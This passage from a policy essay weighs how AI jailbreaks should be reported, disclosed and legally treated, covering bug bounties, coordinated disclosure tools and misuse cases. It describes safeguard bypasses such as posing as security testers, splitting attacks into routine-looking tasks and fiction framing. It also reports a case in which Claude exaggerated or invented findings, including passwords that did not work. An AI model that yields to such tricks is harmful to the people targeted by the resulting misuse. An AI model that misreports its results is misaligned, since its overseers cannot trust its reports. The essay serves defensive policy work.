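One weakness of the first reason is that most of the people a weapons jailbreak endangers are not users. Google could instead assess the impact on those people, as the new severity scales try to do. The second reason is a real problem for any program that pays. If one person hides a request in a poem and another in a song, Google would have to decide whether to pay one reward or two, and a researcher could earn several by rewording a single idea. The third is also reasonable if every jailbreak earns money, since the company could keep paying and never run out of flaws.

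All three reasons support Google's refusal to pay for jailbreak reports better than they support its refusal to accept them. Google could accept the reports without offering a reward, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks, or pay only for reports of universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects. Its third reason would apply almost as well to ordinary software, since large programs always have more bugs to find, yet Google pays for reports of those bugs.

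Google also found AI reports hard to reproduce. Its staff could not always tell whether a report was mistaken, whether they were testing it wrongly, or whether the flaw appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. In its first year, the program received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to change something, a rate similar to Google's other bounty programs. The reports excluded jailbreaks, so they don't show how many jailbreak reports would be useful, but they suggest that AI flaws in general are not unusually hard to act on.

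Google said in the post that it would fund some researchers to study jailbreaks and keep reconsidering the exclusion. A later survey by Longpre and colleagues found that jailbreaks were still not fully in the program. Google's rules covered three of four categories of prompt attack and sent content violations elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives inside the product. A thumbs-down button offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but sent no acknowledgment, and a form for unlawful content had a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak works, the information an engineer would need most.

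### Confidentiality and silence

Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without the company's express consent. OpenAI's rules place all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. Google says of the flaws it accepts that "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, but does not try to control what they publish afterward. Google does not want reports of weapons jailbreaks, however, and the two companies that take them restrict what the researcher can disclose.

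Some secrecy is necessary. A prompt that gets a model to help with chemical weapons is dangerous to publish before the developer blocks it, and the model's answer is dangerous to publish at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the agreements also cover information that would help nobody build a weapon, such as that a certain model had a universal jailbreak and that the company took four months to respond. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developers whose models are affected.

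Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their essay why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some may sign for the money, and others because a bounty may be the only way to reach the people who can fix the problem. But the terms deter some capable testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on a programmers' forum who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was too much to ask. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

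Fear of lawsuits could explain some of the silence from companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, before retreating from it. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it's weak evidence about why any company leaves an email unanswered. Ignoring a warning is not a very good legal strategy either, because the email stays in the company's records and a jury might think worse of a company that read it and did nothing. Understaffed safety teams seem at least as likely to be the reason, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow for that.

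### Promises not to punish researchers

A company's policy on reporting vulnerabilities usually includes a safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and within the policy's scope. If the scope excludes jailbreaks, people who test for them may lose that protection. A jailbreak researcher is then worse off than someone who looks for ordinary flaws on the same company's website, because trying to get harmful answers normally breaks the terms of use, and the company can close her account even if it never sues.

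In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a similar policy, telling prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability". An ordinary jailbreak is probably not a crime under the CFAA, but a law that recognized jailbreaks as vulnerabilities would still make it easier for researchers to rely on the policy.

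In March 2025, a group that included many of the people who later built FLARE-AI proposed a broader arrangement. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) says it would include a checklist for researchers, protections and bounties from companies, and a center to pass reports to everyone concerned. According to the group's website, *Third-Party AI Evaluation*, researchers would have to avoid harming real users and systems, protect people's privacy, test only what the company has put in scope, and give it a chance to fix a flaw before publishing. Companies would offer a safe harbor in return.

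If the rule about scope lets a company exclude jailbreaks and still claim to offer a safe harbor, researchers who report jailbreaks gain nothing from it. The proposal works only if companies also accept a wider range of reports.

The EU code of practice already has a protection of this kind. Developers who signed the safety and security chapter agreed not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators for assessing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, and the developer generally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the promise is for evaluators the developer has given access under the code, so someone who opens an account and starts testing probably cannot rely on it.

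A company's promise binds only that company. If the researcher tests a chatbot that a bank has built on OpenAI's model, a promise from OpenAI does not stop the bank from suing her. A company also cannot permit anyone to possess material that is illegal to hold for any purpose, as AI-generated sexual images of children are in many places. A researcher who saved such an image as proof of a jailbreak could be committing a crime by reporting it.

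### Why a shared jailbreak needs a coordinator

Suppose the researcher's prompt works on five companies' models. She reports it to one company, which blocks it within a week and mentions the technique in a blog post. The other four are now easier to attack, and nobody has told them about the prompt. If the first company's confidentiality agreement covers her finding, she may not be allowed to tell them herself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the agreements unclear on this point.

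The first company a researcher contacts has little reason to notify the others for her. It may not know which competitors have the same weakness, and it gains nothing commercially by finding out. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their rivals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, but a company outside the forum would not benefit, and neither the public nor the researcher can see how much the members share.

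US law may also make companies cautious about sharing information with each other. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they exchange information about cyber threats. Its terms rely on the federal definition of a security control, which seems to leave out filters that block questions about chemical weapons. Two developers who discussed how to fix such a filter might therefore lack this protection. The act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

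A coordinator can solve the timing problem by telling all five companies at once and setting a single date before which nobody publishes. It also finds out whether other products have the same weakness. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the CERT Coordination Center, points out that a person who reports a problem in one model is not checking all the other vendors for it. Those vendors include firms that build products on someone else's model and may not know the model has a problem.

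FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, is meant to get reports to such a coordinator. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. The researcher would answer no, yes and no. A yes to the last question stops the process and brings up advice on which authorities to contact, so that users do not send illegal images to a dozen recipients.

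The form then asks only questions relevant to her earlier answers. Six fields are compulsory, and she can fill in up to about 30. She does not have to decide whether her jailbreak is a vulnerability, a safety problem or a content violation, because Longpre and colleagues accept any behavior that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety or security. The software turns her answers into a standard file that other programs can read, suggests who should receive it, and lets her choose. By default it does not keep a copy, so anyone who broke into FLARE-AI should not find a collection of working jailbreaks.

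Reports could go to VINCE, the platform that Gold Eagle also uses to disclose software flaws. Staff at the CERT Coordination Center review the reports and contact the affected companies if they think it is warranted. McIlvenny says the staff can issue CVE identifiers and public notes. It is unclear whether jailbreaks will get identifiers, since the two that the center published in 2025 did not.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations were receiving reports through it. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations by hand can take a day or more. FLARE-AI could eventually save most of that time, but it cannot ensure that organizations read the reports. Its creators tested early versions by having security researchers report real flaws they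 had previously found, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. It would also pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers. After a period of secrecy, the finder could publish the jailbreak and receive credit. Outside grading would remove developers' temptation to call their own failures minor, but because developers would fund the clearinghouse, it would need rules to keep them from influencing the grades.

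Identity checks would keep some criminals from using the clearinghouse to learn about jailbreaks, but they would also exclude people who will only report anonymously, who might include an employee who has found a flaw in her own company's model. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for attackers. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a breach by deleting the full prompts once developers had blocked them, or by keeping only a description of the technique.

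Another proposal gives outside researchers little role. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco and several other companies have drafted a plan for SAFE, a confidential exchange through which organizations would share security incidents, misbehavior by AI agents and near misses. For example, a company whose agent nearly leaked its customers' records could warn the others. The researcher could not contribute in the same way, because she has only a prompt to share and no incident of her own.

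A coordinator for ordinary software has one strong way to persuade a maker to fix a flaw, which is to publish it when time runs out. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after it first tells the maker. Customers can then protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the faulty product. With a chatbot jailbreak, publishing the researcher's prompt would be reckless, because attackers could use it immediately and the chatbot's customers could do nothing to block it. The coordinator can still publish the model's name, the jailbreak's severity and the number of days the developer has left it open.

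## The case for and against legal recognition

A coordinator can embarrass a developer that leaves a jailbreak open but cannot make it act. That is one reason to want the law to treat attacks on safeguards as security vulnerabilities. The argument for doing so depends on four claims:

1. Safeguards now prevent serious harm.
2. Recording and disclosing attacks on them would reduce that harm.
3. A law can identify these attacks without giving a company's usage policy the force of law.
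4. The cost to research, defense and open-weight models is acceptable.

A public register needs only modest versions of these claims. Penalties or compulsory repairs need much stronger ones.

### How much the bypass contributed

Cases of successful misuse are weak evidence that safeguards prevent harm, because the safeguard failed in each case. They support this claim only if the attacker gained something that was hard to get another way.

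In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool Claude Code to break into organizations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators got past Claude's training by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and by using software that divided the attack into tasks that looked routine.

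Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and write an exploit, and the human operator took two to ten minutes to review and approve the result.

Claude would presumably have refused without the lie, so all of its help to the group depended on the bypass. That help was mostly labor, since the group relied on ordinary open-source hacking tools and its own software mainly connected them to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. An intelligence service could have hired people to do the same work more slowly. The bypass gave the group speed and scale, which would matter even more to a criminal who cannot hire a team.

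The company's September 2026 threat report describes a later operation, consistent with Russian espionage, in which AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models. This is only limited evidence that stronger safeguards work, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers.

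Some evidence about physical attacks comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. They told her that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, had taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions set up AI units, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. When a model refused a request, members might say the details were for a movie, or try another company's model.

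The group got much of its help from AI without bypassing safeguards, because advice on logistics and vehicle repair does not trigger them. It also used AI to copy motorcycle stunts from a film so that fighters could jump over trenches. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump.

Explosives are different because the models did refuse requests for help designing them. One former member said that AI had told the group which chemicals would make its bombs more powerful. If he is right, and the models had at first refused, bypassing those refusals directly helped the group make deadlier weapons. But this is one man's recollection, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or test the latest safeguards.

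Most of the use she describes dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. ASIS International is skeptical, citing tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. If a model answers such a prompt without any trick, its safeguards don't cover that prompt, and a law about circumvention would not help because the user has not circumvented anything.

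*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the evidence so far. Tests of the capabilities that safeguards restrict provide better evidence that safeguards matter. In the Firefox test, for example, the model behind Fable 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. It is therefore plausible that safeguards on the strongest models prevent serious harm, but this claim rests more on what those models could do than on what anyone has yet done with them.

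### Whether a public record would reduce the harm

In both cases the trick was already known. Asking for forbidden details as part of a story is one of the oldest jailbreaks, so developers would have learned nothing new from a registry entry for it. The espionage group's claim to be testing defenses worked in 2025, and much the same claim still worked when LayerX tried it in 2026. Anthropic didn't fix the problem even after LayerX reported it, so a public registry entry probably wouldn't have led to a fix either.

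Disclosure should do more good when the weakness is new to developers, as with the encryption key that some companies shared across a family of models. Secrecy protects less when attackers have their own ways of sharing methods, as with the trainers who visited Boko Haram's camps. Some jailbreakers publish their work anyway. Resilient Cyber cites one, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator and publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5 with look-alike characters and fictional stories.

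NIST would struggle to record every working prompt in the NVD. It fell far behind in analyzing new entries in early 2024, and software makers and researchers now add more than 40,000 a year to the CVE list. At the rate FAR.AI measured in its random attacks, Grok 4.5 alone would have about six million universal jailbreaks. A usable register would have to list techniques rather than individual prompts, and FAR.AI built all its attacks from only 67 techniques.

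A public entry could also help attackers. Leaving out full prompts and harmful answers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, deals with most of the danger, but not when a trick is so simple that a one-line description reveals it. Such tricks are usually well known already. Warner's bill would exempt reports to its incident database from public-records laws, but the U.S. Senate text has no matching protection in its section on the NVD and CVE. A sensible amendment would let NIST and CISA withhold the method.

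An entry that omits the jailbreak method is of little use to a hosted chatbot's existing customers, who cannot patch it themselves. The entry could still help companies choosing a model, as well as officials and other developers who receive the details privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want published totals showing how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took, which they think could provide a basis for compulsory deadlines. A register would then reduce harm mainly by showing which developers are slow to fix jailbreaks, though nobody has shown that it would make them faster.

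### Private rules and free speech

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may get material that is lawful to write and read but that the developer has chosen to block, such as a sexual story about consenting adults or a savage satire of a president. Another user may jailbreak the same chatbot and get instructions for making a nerve agent.

Warner's clause covers both attacks, subject to the doubts about his bill's general definition. It applies regardless of what a safety or alignment mechanism is for, so a developer could change what counts as a vulnerability by editing its usage policy. For example, if a company banned its model from making jokes about the company's founder, a way around that ban would count as a vulnerability.

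A supporter can reply that security law has always protected private choices. The owner of a server decides who may read a file, and breaking in is as much a breach when the file is a lunch menu as when it is the payroll. This reply works well when a developer reserves a capability for some customers, but less well for a rule about content. The server's owner controls access to their own files, whereas the chatbot's developer controls what a customer may write with its tool.

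The free speech objection builds on that difference. The First Amendment restricts the US government, not private companies, so a developer may refuse to produce satire. The government would find it much harder to justify a law that punished a user for obtaining the satire anyway, or that required the developer to prevent other users from obtaining it. Warner's bill as it stands would only list the bypass in a register, which punishes nobody, so the objection to it is weak. The objection would become serious if a later law attached penalties or compulsory repairs to the same definition.

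US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The user's prompt is more likely to count as speech because a person wrote it. Kilovaty wants prosecutors to pursue some jailbreaks but accepts that other manipulation of AI may be protected speech or security research.

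The government has more room to act against help with making weapons. Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A penalty for jailbreaking a model, without a similar requirement, would treat a screenwriter who asks for details of a bomb and truthfully says they are for a movie the same as Boko Haram's members, who said this falsely.

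Lawmakers could avoid most of this by listing the harms in the statute. The law might cover only safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, destructive malware and sexual images of children. A developer could still forbid erotic fiction, but bypassing that rule would have no legal significance. Such drafting is possible, since the ban on circumvention tools in Warner's own SAFE AI Act covers only controls against child pornography.

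A narrow list would leave out political disinformation, where safeguards are weak and much of the material is lawful. The Indian Express reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their misinformation prompts always worked on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models succeeded. Leaving out disinformation is a real drawback, but it seems better than giving officials a say in which political claims a chatbot should refuse to write.

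With specified harms, the law can distinguish the nerve agent from the satire without consulting anyone's usage policy. Warner's present wording cannot.

### Researchers, defenders and downloaded models

Legal recognition could help researchers if it only recorded their findings, because the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research refers to vulnerabilities. Any promise of protection should depend on what people do, not on whether they call themselves researchers. According to Anthropic, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies it had also broken into and extorted.

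The harm to defenders could be larger. Resilient Cyber's article reports that while its writer was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, the model's classifier triggered and switched him to Opus 4.8. A developer with an open vulnerability on a government list has a reason to make its filters even stricter, and the list would not show the harmless work they then block. Each entry could report how much harmless work the filters block alongside the attack's success rate.

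Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into vulnerability handling, which normally involves a vendor who can repair a product, an attacker who exploits it and a victim who uses or owns it. When someone alters a downloaded model, who fills each role depends on what happens to the copy.

| What happens | Vendor | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person removes the refusals and keeps the copy | The original developer, who cannot reach it | The copy's owner, who may be entitled to change it | Nobody, unless the owner later harms a stranger |
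| A person publishes the altered copy | Arguably that person | Nobody has attacked a system | Anyone harmed by a later user |
| A company unknowingly installs a copy that an outsider has tampered with | The distributor, and perhaps the company itself | The outsider | The company and its customers |

Only the tampered copy looks like an ordinary security problem, and existing definitions already cover it. In the other two cases, a report would have no useful recipient. The original developer can improve the next model but cannot patch copies on other people's computers, and the person who removed the refusals does not want them restored.

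Treating that person as a new vendor would also be hard. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and removing refusals takes far less. A license that forbids harmful uses gives the developer a contract claim if it can find the person, but many open licenses allow almost any change.

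If the ability to remove a model's refusals counts as a vulnerability, nearly every open-weight model has one that nobody can fix. A vulnerability register could list it once for the whole class. Listing it separately for each model would add no information and would make open releases look negligent compared with hosted ones. Requiring a fix would be worse, because it would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Some people would favor such a ban for the most dangerous models, but Congress should debate it openly rather than adopt it through a definition of "vulnerability".

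The bill's testing provisions deal with open models better, because the NSA would get access before release, when the developer can still change its mind. But the bill's remedy for late compliance, which includes withdrawing the model, would do little once people had downloaded the weights.

The burden on open models and defenders is therefore acceptable if the register only lists techniques and leaves private copies alone. It would be much harder to accept if legal recognition created a duty to fix the vulnerabilities.

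### Alternatives to recognition

Other arrangements could do some of this work, and lawmakers could combine several. They treat the two jailbreaks differently.

| Approach | Lawful satire or sexual story | Nerve agent instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate register of AI flaws | An entry, probably of low priority | An entry without the prompt |
| Safety incident reporting | Nothing to report | A report, if the rules cover increased risk as well as actual harm |
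| Product liability | Usually no injury and no claim | A possible claim, after someone is hurt |
| Contract terms alone | Usually a closed account at most | Usually a closed account, unless the user commits another offense |
| Recognition above a severity threshold | No legal effect | Legal effect, if the scale covers chemical weapons |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the clearest case for handling AI flaws separately, through their clearinghouse. A register built for jailbreaks could group one technique across many companies' models, which the CVE list does poorly. It could also record the bypass that produced the satire without implying that the government objects to satire. The case for it would be stronger if a trial showed that developers fixed jailbreaks faster once an outsider published how many days each had gone unfixed. A second register would be harder to justify if the organizations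 that assign CVE numbers began giving them to jailbreaks consistently.

Incident reporting starts from harm or danger, so it depends much less on the company's content rules. Warner's bill already includes a voluntary version. Juelich wants companies and governments to share evidence of terrorist use sooner. Her interviews suggest this would help because Boko Haram's units spread their questions over several companies and moved between accounts, so no single company could have seen the whole pattern. Reporting would look more valuable if the companies' old records showed that several of them had noticed parts of the pattern without telling each other than if none had noticed anything.

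In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against SB 3444, a bill to shield developers from liability that OpenAI at first supported, and that an Anthropic spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

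Liability gives developers a reason to build stronger safeguards without a regulator deciding what those safeguards should block. But if a criminal used a chatbot to help make a nerve agent, the victims would have to prove that a defect in the chatbot helped cause the attack. That would be hard, because the criminal chose to carry out the attack and might have found the same help in an open model. A lawsuit also comes too late for the people already hurt. The case for liability depends partly on whether earlier lawsuits have led developers to strengthen their safeguards, or whether fear of lawsuits has made them ignore reports of flaws.

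Relying on contract terms alone is close to what Google and others do now with ordinary jailbreaks, and it fits EFF's broader wish to keep computer crime law narrow. Its great advantage is that the satirist would lose an account at worst. Anthropic enforces its terms on a fair scale, and studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber parts of its usage policy. The figure does not measure how many of the banned users came back under another name. A low rate of return would be the best evidence for leaving matters to contract, but Boko Haram members told Juelich that they moved to other accounts.

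Several sources partly support legal recognition for jailbreaks above a severity threshold. Anthropic wants a shared scale so that developers and governments can discuss a jailbreak in consistent terms, though that is not a request for a new legal category. Resilient Cyber wants a body independent of the developers to maintain such a scale. Kilovaty would criminalize only a limited set of dangerous jailbreaks. A threshold would exclude the satire and keep most trivial reports out of the registries. It would also have kept the government from treating Amazon's prompt as an emergency, if Anthropic's evidence about weaker models was right.

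A threshold for catastrophes could exclude the misuse with the most evidence. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, criticizes AI laboratories for concentrating on catastrophic risks and underrepresenting terrorist exploitation. Boko Haram asked for help with conventional bombs and raids, which might kill too few people to rate above moderate on a scale built around catastrophe. The list of specified harms should therefore include serious help with explosives and attacks on people, even when the likely death toll is small.

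A threshold is also useful only if different people apply it consistently. Before giving one legal force, Congress could direct NIST to send the same 20 jailbreaks to several developers, the UK AI Security Institute and an outside laboratory, and compare their ratings. If the ratings mostly agreed, a court or an agency could use the threshold. If the raters disagreed as widely as Anthropic and the White House did in June 2026, the threshold would not be ready for a statute.
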